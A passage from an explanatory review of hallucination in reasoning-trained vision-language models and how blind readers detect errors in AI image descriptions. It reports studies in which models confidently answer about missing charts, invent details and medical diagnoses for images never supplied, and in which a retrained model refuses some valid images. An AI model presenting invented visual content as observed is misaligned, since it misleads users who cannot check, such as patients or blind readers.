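| MM-Eureka-7B | Reinforcement only | 62.0% | 139.6 | 54.0% | 450.5 | 0.55 |
| MM-R1-7B | Reinforcement only | 60.3% | 139.6 | 54.0% | 430.0 | 0.57 |
| Ocean-R1-7B | Reinforcement only | 62.3% | 90.4 | 51.8% | 262.2 | 0.63 |

Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the four trained with reinforcement learning alone averaged 62.0% on perception, against 57.5% for the two that also had fine-tuning. Those two wrote the longest chains on the perception questions. But six models is a small sample, and the pattern doesn't hold among the smaller models, where Curr-ReFT beat LLM-R1. The teams also used different training data, from 6,000 examples for MM-R1 to more than 150,000 for R1-OneVision. Liu and colleagues did not retrain any models under controlled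 conditions, and they call their conclusions about training observational.

### Longer and shorter chains

To find out whether the length of the chain matters, the researchers made five of the models write more or less before answering. They used three methods:

- A fixed token budget, which cuts the reasoning off at a set length.
- Staged extension, in which the model reasons up to a limit and then continues after the researchers append the word "Wait".
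- Steering, which changes the model's internal activations while it writes.

For steering, they sorted a model's responses into long and short ones and averaged the activations over each group at every layer. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with length. They then added a multiple of it to the activations:

$$d = S_{\text{long}} - S_{\text{short}} \qquad S_{\text{steered}} = S + \alpha d$$

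where $S$ stands for the activations and $\alpha$ runs from −0.15 to 0.15. Larger values of $\alpha$ make the chain longer.

As chains got longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell. The best length depended on the task. Problems from MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, tended to benefit from longer chains, while MMHal-Bench scores peaked at short or moderate lengths. A weakness of the steering results is that harder questions probably produce longer chains, so the direction $d$ may reflect difficulty as well as length. The responses used to compute $d$ also came from the test benchmarks themselves.

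The researchers then kept the format of the chain but left it empty. Accuracy on both kinds of task fell well below the level with a chain of normal length. On perception questions, the base model without a long chain already did better than the retrained model with one, and emptying the chain made the retrained model worse still. At least part of its loss must therefore come from the changed weights. Some of the drop with an empty chain may come from the unfamiliar format, because these models were not trained on empty chains. In either case, a user who suppresses the chain of a reasoning-trained model should not expect it to perform like the base model.

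RH-AUC summarises the trade-off over all lengths in one number. At each length, the researchers measure accuracy on the reasoning questions ($R$) and on the perception questions ($H$), and rescale both so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest 1. They sort the pairs by $R$, plot them and compute the area under the curve:

$$\text{RH-AUC} = \sum_{i} \frac{R_{i+1} - R_i}{2}\,\bigl(H_{i+1} + H_i\bigr)$$

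Suppose a hypothetical model scores 44%, 50% and 52% on reasoning with short, medium and long chains, and 62%, 63% and 55% on perception. With each set of scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the (reasoning, perception) pairs are (0, 0.875), (0.75, 1) and (1, 0), and the area under the line joining them is 0.70 + 0.13 = 0.83. A model whose perception fell linearly as its reasoning improved would score 0.5. The published scores run from 0.46 to 0.63, so most of the nine models are not far from that linear decline.

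If the rescaling uses each model's own lowest and highest scores, as the formula suggests, a model with every score 20 points lower would also get 0.83. In the published results, Ocean-R1-3B has a slightly higher RH-AUC than ThinkLite-VL-7B (0.53 against 0.52), although it answered 10.5 points fewer of the perception questions correctly and 4.8 points fewer of the reasoning questions. RH-AUC describes how a model's perception and reasoning scores change with length, and the plain accuracies are a better guide to which model makes fewer mistakes.

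### Visual attention and the language prior

Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to attention. Their reasoning model paid less attention to visual tokens than its base model at every depth of the network, and more to the words of the instruction. When they lengthened the chain by steering, visual attention fell further. In their example, the model correctly found a grey wall with a chain of ordinary length but answered incorrectly with a longer one. They conclude that the model relies more on its language prior as the chain grows.

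Any added text tends to reduce attention to the image, as an inserted caption did in Li and Zhang's tests, so a drop in attention alone doesn't prove harm. A more direct test is to check whether errors in the chain reappear in the final text.

Most comparisons of reasoning-trained models with their base models test only question answering, but *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares their captions. Two reasoning-trained models, MM-Eureka and R1-Onevision, wrote a chain and then a caption, and the study applied CHAIR to each part separately. When the chain contained a false object, most captions also contained one, a higher rate than in the base model's captions. When the chain contained no false objects, the caption almost always had none either.

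The researchers call this a causal analysis, but they did not alter any chains. A cluttered photograph could easily produce errors in both the chain and the caption without one causing the other. Experiments that changed the text, such as Peng and colleagues' correction of single sentences, provide stronger evidence that false text spreads.

Fang and colleagues' remedy, C3PO, trains the model in two stages. In the first, the model writes chains for 20,000 image questions, and a scoring program removes the 10% of tokens that carry the least information, mostly function words and transitions. The model then learns to produce the shortened chains with its original answers. This stage adds no new information about any image. In the second stage, the model learns to prefer chains that a stronger model, Qwen3-VL, has corrected against the image. The rejected chains include the model's own output,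 chains it wrote with 30% of the image hidden, and chains it wrote when told to invent plausible details.

The table shows the results for captions of 300 COCO photographs, in per cent.

| Model | CHAIR-S, original | Shortened chains only | Both stages | CHAIR-I, original | Shortened chains only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Orsta-R1 | 40.7 | 39.7 | 35.3 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
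| MM-Eureka | 44.0 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| MM-R1 | 37.0 | 35.3 | 35.0 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| ThinkLite | 41.7 | 41.3 | 38.0 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 7.3 |

Shortening the chains lowered CHAIR-I in all five models, by 0.3 to 0.8 points, which gives some support to the idea that filler text does harm. But it barely changed the share of captions with an error (CHAIR-S), and raised that share in R1-Onevision. With both stages, CHAIR-S fell by 3.4 points on average, or about ten captions out of 300, and the captions did not get shorter. In a separate test, a model judge graded detailed descriptions sentence by sentence. The share of hallucinated sentences from Orsta-R1 fell from 30.6% to 26.3%, while its descriptions became longer.

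The POPE results fit the language-prior account less well. On the adversarial split, the accuracy and F1 scores imply that, before C3PO was applied, the five models wrongly confirmed only 2% to 8% of the absent objects but denied 28% to 32% of the present ones. A model led by its language prior would show the opposite pattern, as InstructBLIP did on the same split. C3PO raised accuracy on this split by 0.4 to 2.2 points. By the same calculation, all of that gain came from confirming more of the present objects, and wrong confirmations became slightly more common in every model.

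### "Divergent thinking" inside the chain

Reduced attention to the image is an old explanation of hallucination that also applies to models that don't write a chain of thought. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause specific to reasoning-trained models. They had R1-Onevision describe photographs in detail and found a correlation above 0.96 between the rate of false objects in the chain and the rate in the final description. Excluding attention to the instructions, less than 4% of the model's attention went to the image while it wrote the final description, and the rest went to its own chain.

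They then cut the chains into segments and labelled each as normal or "divergent". In divergent segments, the model reasons by association, moving from what it has described to what might go with it. GPT-5 proposed the labels and three graduate-level annotators checked them. Divergent segments had about five times the hallucination rate of normal ones.

A fivefold difference is large, but the two measures partly overlap. Associative text goes beyond the picture almost by definition, and an annotator may be more inclined to call a passage associative if it mentions something that isn't in the photograph. The finding also does not show that the cause is unique to reasoning-trained models, since ordinary captions speculate about moods and purposes too, and the researchers did not label captions from a base model for comparison. It does locate the problem more precisely than chain length does.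 On this account, a short chain that speculates would be riskier than a long one that keeps to the picture.

The remedy needs no training. Before the model writes, the system runs the image through it and treats each visual token as if it were about to produce a word, which gives the probability of every word in the vocabulary at every visual token. For a word $y$ and $m$ visual tokens with probabilities $p_i(y)$, the "visual entropy" is

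$$E(y) = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(y)\,\log p_i(y)}{\log m}$$

The score should be low when the support for a word comes from a few places in the image and close to 1 when it is spread evenly across it. As printed, though, the formula also gives a score near zero to a word with almost no probability anywhere, so it would miss an invented object. The method presumably rescales the probabilities to sum to one before computing the score.

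If the word the model is about to write scores above 0.5, the system multiplies the probability of every candidate word by $e^{-0.75\,E(y)}$, where $E(y)$ is that candidate's score. In the example of the rucksack under the café table, with invented numbers, the model gives "dog" a probability of 50% and "rucksack" 30%. The support for "dog" is spread evenly over the image, so its score is 1, while "rucksack" scores 0.1. After the penalty, "dog" has a weight of 0.50 × 0.47 = 0.24 and "rucksack" has 0.30 × 0.93 = 0.28, so the model writes "rucksack".

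The researchers tested the penalty on different parts of the chain with PixelReasoner, a model that can look at cropped parts of an image while it reasons.

| Steps that receive the penalty | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Accuracy on MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 7.8% | 62.6% |
| Normal steps only | 21.8% | 7.7% | 62.7% |
| The whole chain | 16.1% | 5.7% | 61.4% |
| Divergent steps only | 15.4% | 5.3% | 64.0% |

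Penalising only the divergent steps lowered the share of captions with a false object (CHAIR-S) by 6.6 points and slightly improved results in mathematics. The same penalty on normal steps had almost no effect, but this is weaker support for the theory than it appears, because the method defines normal steps as those with low visual entropy, which left the penalty little to act on. CHAIR-S also fell by 7 to 8 points in R1-Onevision and in a third model, GRIT. The result tables include neither caption length nor the share of visible objects mentioned, so some of the gain may come from captions that are shorter or mention fewer objects.

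The two remedies cannot be compared by their CHAIR scores because R1-Onevision scored differently in the two tests even before any remedy. Its CHAIR-S was 36.7% in Fang and colleagues' test and 23.2% in Ma and colleagues', but its CHAIR-I was lower in the first test, at 8.2% against 9.4%. The base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had a CHAIR-S of 35.6% and a CHAIR-I of 9.9% in the 2026 paper on choosing and rewriting captions. On CHAIR-S, the retrained model therefore looks slightly worse than its base in Fang and colleagues' test and much better in Ma and colleagues'. Only a test of both models on the same photographs with the same prompt can show which is right.

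### Whether each step is true to the image

Final answers reveal little about the steps that came before them. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, graded the steps directly. They had a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, split each chain into sentences and mark each as perception, which describes the image, or reasoning, which works with facts already stated. The judge then marked every perception sentence as faithful to the picture or not. Their measure is

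$$\text{unfaithful perception rate} = \frac{\text{unfaithful perception sentences}}{\text{all perception sentences}}$$

To check the judge, two people labelled 300 chains by hand. The judge's labels agreed closely with theirs on which sentences were perception (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement) and moderately on which were faithful (0.69). Having the judge describe the image before grading, a form of describe-first prompting, raised agreement on faithfulness from 0.66 to 0.69. Asking it to give reasons as well lowered agreement to 0.65.

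On MMVP, the retrained model ThinkLite-VL had an unfaithful perception rate of 8.4% per perception sentence. If each chain had five such sentences and the errors were independent, about 36% of chains would contain at least one false statement about the picture. The model answered 35.0% of the questions correctly.

A right answer can follow a false step for several reasons. The false sentence may be irrelevant to the question, as can happen when the model describes the image before answering. The model may also not use its chain. Uppaal and colleagues point out that a network can get an answer directly from its internal features, through habit or a shortcut, and then write the chain to justify it. In a multiple-choice test, some answers are also right by luck.

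*MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out the steps needed to answer each of 1,340 questions from existing benchmarks, and people corrected them. A language model then compared each chain with these steps. Fewer than 15% of the chains that led to correct answers contained a hallucination, compared with more than 30% of those that led to wrong answers. If a model answered 65% of questions correctly and the two rates were 12% and 35%, about four in ten of its chains with a hallucination would still end in the right answer.

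False perception was the most common kind of hallucination in these chains, but it was less closely tied to wrong answers than false reasoning was. This helps to explain why question-answering tests can miss perceptual errors, which matter in image description because the perceptual statements are the output. For image description, the reported rates are probably too low, because the judge could not see the images and looked for errors in the steps that the question required. An invented object elsewhere in the chain may not have counted. The real chains of GPT-5, o3 and the Gemini models are also hidden, so the researchers had to ask these models to write steps in the visible answer.

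*MM-THEBench* gives only weak support to the claim that long chains cause false perception. For the five models in the published comparison, relative chain length had a correlation of 0.05 to 0.12 with perception errors and 0.05 to 0.23 with reasoning errors. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation. The models are also mostly newer and larger than the ones in RH-Bench, and larger models coped better with long chains there as well. These results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 behave with their chains switched on and off. Luo and colleagues found that models released in 2026 still overlooked missing parts in edited photographs, but their test did not vary the amount of thinking.

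Uppaal and colleagues also tried to correct the unfaithful steps. A second model looks for the first unfaithful sentence in a chain, and the original model rewrites it, usually within three attempts, then continues the chain. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the checker, the unfaithful rate on MMVP fell from 8.4% to 1.7% and accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. With a large Qwen model as the checker, the rate fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%, so more faithful steps did not reliably produce better answers.

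When ThinkLite-VL checked its own work, the rate fell only to 6.5%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from using a stronger checker that has seen the image. Some of it may also come from the choice of judge, since the best checker and the judge were both Claude models and may miss the same errors.

### Abstract visual tasks where thinking helped

In *VisRes Bench*, Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues (2025) found gains from thinking on puzzles in which both the question and the answer options are pictures. In Level 1, the model picks which of four patches fills a gap in a photograph, or which photograph matches one that is mostly covered. Level 2 uses a grid of photographs with one cell missing, in which colour, number or orientation follows a rule. Level 3 combines several such rules. The table gives accuracy with thinking off and on or, for GPT-5, with low and high effort. Guessing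 scores 25%.

| Level | GPT-5, low → high | MiMo-VL, off → on | Qwen3-VL-4B, off → on | Qwen3-VL-30B, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, completing a picture | 31.4 → 32.6 | 23.9 → 29.2 | 23.2 → 28.2 | 23.6 → 31.2 |
| 2, one rule | 47.0 → 49.8 | 26.7 → 39.2 | 24.1 → 37.2 | 28.3 → 46.8 |
| 3, several rules | 32.9 → 34.4 | 25.2 → 25.2 | 23.5 → 26.3 | 24.0 → 31.4 |

Without thinking, the open models did little better than chance. Thinking helped them most at Level 2, where they gained 12.5 to 18.5 points. The paper reports that thinking helped all models at all levels, but MiMo-VL gained nothing at Level 3. At Level 1, the most purely perceptual task, the open models gained 5 to 8 points and GPT-5 gained about 1 point. People averaged about 90% at that level.

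Level 2 suits a written chain because the model can note the colour or number in each cell and then compare the notes. When the researchers replaced the pictures with text such as "3 blue globes", GPT-5 solved 85.0% of Level 2 and 66.0% of Level 3, so it could follow the rules well enough and failed mostly at reading the pictures. In a separate test on single cells, GPT-5 named the colour correctly 97.6% of the time and the number 94.2% of the time, but the orientation only 49.6% of the time, and a longer chain can't make up for a misread orientation.

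Increasing image resolution improved GPT-5's accuracy more than increasing its reasoning effort. Enlarging the image from 512 to 2048 pixels on each side raised Level 1 accuracy by 11.3 points and Level 3 accuracy by 8.4 points. The starting scores in that experiment differ from those above (45.2% instead of 32.6% at Level 1), so the two sets of gains are only roughly comparable.

*VisRes Bench* and *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* disagree less than they seem to. *VisRes Bench* switches thinking on and off in models built to use it, while *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* compares retrained models with their base models. The empty-chain experiment is consistent with both, because the retrained models needed their chains there too. The tasks also differ. Finding a rule across nine pictures takes several steps, while checking whether a wall is grey takes one. Describing a photograph involves many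 single-step judgements, so the losses in RH-Bench are probably more relevant to it than the gains at Level 2.

*Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), a benchmark of visual illusions and anomalies, also lists reasoning models separately. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking averaged 59.7% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B averaged 49.7%. The gap can't be attributed to thinking, because the models are a generation apart and differ greatly in size.

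### Training that ties the chain to the picture

Reinforcement learning for reasoning ordinarily rewards the final answer, so the model can neglect the image while reasoning. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* studies this by removing or replacing the image information needed for the answer, during both training and testing, so that the model can reason only from invented content. It concludes that hallucination plays a larger part in this kind of training than researchers had recognised.

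Several teams have changed the training to keep models using the image as they reason. *Visionary-R1* (2025) trains a model to write a caption before it reasons, so the describe-first step comes from training instead of the prompt. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, use a method called VAPO that strengthens the role of visual evidence during reasoning. With VAPO, the image's share of attention fell more slowly as the chain grew. Accuracy rose steadily, whereas their baseline's dropped sharply. These results come from question answering and do not show whether the intermediate text is true.

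GRIT (2025) writes bounding boxes into its chain, so that a step refers to a marked part of the image. In Ma and colleagues' tests, before they applied their remedy, GRIT's captions had a CHAIR-S of 23.8%, about the same as the 23.2% of R1-Onevision, which writes ordinary text chains. On POPE's adversarial split, GRIT wrongly confirmed only about 2% of absent objects but denied about 43% of present ones, by the same calculation as before. GRIT has 3 billion parameters and R1-Onevision 7 billion, so part of the difference may come from size. Even so, coordinates evidently don't guarantee a complete or accurate description.

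Looking at the image again may help a model more than writing a longer chain of thought. *BLINK-Twice* (Ye et al., 2025) found that chain-of-thought prompting and self-criticism could improve scores on its perception benchmark but often made the reasoning unstable and repetitive. Giving models repeated views of the image improved performance across models. A bounding box in the chain of thought could also prompt a human reader to look again. If the model draws a box around a rucksack and calls it a dog, a reader who can see the photograph will spot the mistake, but the box does not help a reader who cannot see it.

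## Tests without an image and studies of users who cannot check

A reader who cannot see the photograph has only the model's text to go on. Several teams have tested how far that text can be trusted by asking models about an image without providing it. A model that relies on the image should reply that there isn't one.

### Charts removed from the prompt

OpenAI removed every chart from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, and counted how often models still answered the questions. According to *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the reasoning model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

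During GPT-5's training, OpenAI removed important content from some requests, such as the image a question was about, and rewarded the model for saying that it could not do the task. The 9% therefore shows that training can largely remove the fault, but not that GPT-5 had become better at using images.

The improvement did not carry over to later models. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.1 answered about 34% of the questions when their charts were missing. GPT-5.2 answered 88.8% when the prompt set strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", and 54% when the rules were looser. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 put following the required format ahead of saying that it had no image. That explains the gap between 54% and 88.8%, but not why GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 even under the looser rules. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the share of deceptive responses in ordinary ChatGPT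 traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so an average over everyday use can improve while this fault gets worse.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives no missing-image rate among its safety results. It reports deception only on prompts that resemble ordinary traffic.

A model that may write only an integer cannot mention that a chart is missing. A describe-first prompt lets it do so, but also asks for a description as though an image were there. OpenAI's results do not show which effect is stronger.

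### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They wrote 200 open questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without images or any other instructions. They counted a response as a "mirage" if it described visual details without expressing doubt or noting that the image was missing. Every model, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added the kind of instructions that benchmarks commonly use, most models did it 90% to 100% of the time.

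GPT-5's rate here is far above the 9% that OpenAI reported, but the tests differed. OpenAI used only charts, and a model that has learned to notice a missing chart may still not notice a missing X-ray. OpenAI's figure is for GPT-5 with thinking, while Asadi and colleagues also ran the GPT models with reasoning turned off. The two teams also judged responses differently.

The invented descriptions included details as specific as car number plates and expiry dates. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases far more often, including heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose photograph fails to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

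Two other 2026 papers found similar rates with other models and with blank or irrelevant images. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on 19,004 samples and found mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found rates between 45.0% and 88.2% in the ten models it started from. It attributes the fault to training data, which contain no examples with missing or mismatched images, so training does not teach models how to respond to them.

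Both papers also offer remedies. Miah and colleagues use CLIP to check whether the image fits the question before the system answers, which cut the mirage rate to 7.5%. This check would not catch a caption that adds a dog to a real café terrace, because the photograph does fit the question. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* retrains part of the model, which cut the rates to between 2.9% and 18.1%. The remaining mirages came from real images of the right kind but from the wrong case, such as another patient's scan. The retrained models also sometimes refused to answer when the image was valid.

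### What a fluent description proves

Models also score well on image benchmarks when they aren't given the images. The table is based on counts and scores that Asadi and colleagues published for two medical benchmarks. The questions in both have five options, so guessing would score about 20%.

| Model | MicroVQA, no image | With image | MedXpertQA-MM, no image | With image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
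| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 43.9% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 49.2% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 37.9% | 77.8% |

The researchers state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without the image was greater than the gain from adding it. In these figures, that is not true of Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 36.7 points from the images on MicroVQA and 39.9 on MedXpertQA-MM. Still, all three models scored far above chance without images.

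Some of that accuracy comes from clues in the wording. To see how far such clues go, the researchers trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays. On a held-out part of the same benchmark, it beat every leading vision-language model and, by more than 10% on average, radiologists. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

On MMMU-Pro without images, GPT-5.1 scored higher in 23 of 30 subjects when the prompt did not mention the missing image than when the model was told the image was missing and asked to guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model behaving as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when guessing. They did not examine the model's internal workings, so this remains a hypothesis. The score difference does mean that asking a model to guess is a poor way to find questions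 that need no image.

One proposal is to remove every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. On MicroVQA this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The fall exaggerates the problem, because the procedure also removes easy questions and those a model guessed correctly by luck. A score below 20% suggests that the wording of many remaining questions points to a wrong option.

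Adding the images raised accuracy by 17 to 40 points in the table, so the models did not ignore them. But a fluent description or a detailed chain of visual reasoning does not prove that the model used an image, because the same model can write one without an image. For the same reason, a judge needs access to the image to check the individual steps of a chain for faithfulness.

A better test compares two responses to the same prompt, one with the image and one without. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label responses, but treats the label only as a proxy. If the two answers match, the model may still have used the image. For example, a model asked the colour of a stop sign would probably answer "red" with or without the image. A match on a detail the prompt could not suggest, such as the curved handle of an umbrella, would be much harder to explain without the image.

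Chained prompts make it easier for a model to produce mirages, because a later call can draw on earlier text, as LLaVA did when it copied RegionGPT's scene caption. Rerunning the last call without the crop would show which details depend on the crop and which the model can produce from the earlier text alone.

### How blind readers notice errors

Millions of blind and low-vision people can now get image descriptions from vision-language models through services such as Be My AI, but they usually cannot check the text against the picture. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) gives examples of errors. A model may put a family picture in an empty frame, leave out the warning on a medicine label or read "6mg" as "8mg", and a wrong dose matters far more than most invented objects.

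People who cannot see the image have developed their own checks, such as retaking the photograph from another angle, running it through several apps, using touch or hearing, or asking someone who can see. Context also helps, since an accordion in a description of a kitchen is probably a mistake. In a study of *SPICA* (2024), a system for exploring videos through spoken descriptions, one participant heard only one voice although the description mentioned two people. He checked the descriptions of neighbouring frames, which mentioned only one person, and worked out that the first description was wrong. Other participants could not resolve such conflicts and skipped the description.

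These checks take time, and a still photograph has no soundtrack. According to research summarised in *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), errors remain hard to detect without sight, and some users treat AI tools as more authoritative than they are. The paper also reports that users of ImageExplorer, a system that lets blind people explore an image by touch in layers, became more sceptical of AI errors than people who read a caption. The layers resemble the steps of a region-by-region prompt, except that the reader chooses which to explore and in what order.

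### Nine descriptions, split into facts

Chen and colleagues automated the habit of comparing several apps. Their system works in five stages:

1. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each describe the image three times from the same prompt.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a chain-of-thought prompt and a few examples, splits the nine descriptions into single facts, such as "the shirt is red".
3. It groups the facts about the same thing, including those that conflict, such as "the shirt is orange".
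4. It merges each group into a sentence, joins conflicting versions with "or" and can add how many descriptions support each version.
5. It writes a short summary of what the models agree on, where they disagree and what only one of them mentions.

In one example, a coffee table's top was marble in five of the nine descriptions, glass in three and wood in one. The *Patch Matters* pipeline also sorts sentences by agreement, but it filters out the doubtful ones, whereas here readers see the disagreement and decide what to believe.

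The researchers tested the system with 15 blind and low-vision people aged 22 to 57, all regular users of AI descriptions. Nine were totally blind and six had some light perception. Each person reviewed nine difficult images, including blurry photographs, charts, maps and pictures that called for an opinion. They received a single description for three images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged description with its summary for the remaining three. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything false, speculative or based on opinion, and then rated how reliable the text seemed.

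| Result | Single description | List of nine | Merged facts and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims correctly flagged, total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims correctly flagged, total | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims wrongly flagged as false or speculative, total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

With a single description, participants flagged only seven false claims in 45 attempts, yet rated the text 5.78 out of 7. With the merged version, they flagged nine times as many. Wrong flags also increased, but their share of all claims flagged as false or speculative fell from about 22% to 13%. Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred some form of comparison to a single description, and 11 liked the short summary best.

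The counts overstate how much better people became at spotting errors, because nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one. The merged version and the plain list did not differ significantly in the number of claims flagged, so most of the gain came from having several descriptions. Grouping the facts mainly saves a screen-reader user from listening to nine texts and remembering the differences.

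The fall in perceived reliability was appropriate because the researchers had chosen difficult images. With a clear photograph, a list of small disagreements might make people distrust an accurate description.

Agreement can mislead here too, as in *Patch Matters*. If all three models mistake the rucksack under the café table for a dog, the dog will appear under "agreements". A missing image would probably be easier to catch, since Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses varied from run to run when scans were missing.

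### What readers take as a sign of error

The study also recorded why people flagged a claim, which no caption benchmark measures. With several descriptions, 94% to 96% of flags came from inconsistency. With a single description, 13 of the 24 flags came from a lack of detail, such as a description of medication that left out the dosage. Five came from tentative wording and four from past experience with AI tools.

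This is a concern for step-by-step prompts, which tend to produce longer and more detailed captions. Readers relied most on missing detail to notice omissions, and a caption that fills the gap with an invented dosage would remove that sign. Such a caption could be less accurate and still seem more reliable. Chen and colleagues did not test this, because they used chain-of-thought prompting to sort finished descriptions, not to write them.

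Showing the steps might help some readers notice when an object in the final caption is missing from the model's own list. But if a false object carries over from the list to the caption, the repetition would look like confirmation. Separate descriptions from different models at least do not copy from one another. Reading the steps also takes time, which is a burden for someone who listens to a description from start to finish.

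A direct test would give blind participants stepwise and single-call descriptions of the same photographs, matched for length. A sighted annotator would record every error in each description, so the study could compare both the number of errors and the share that participants noticed.
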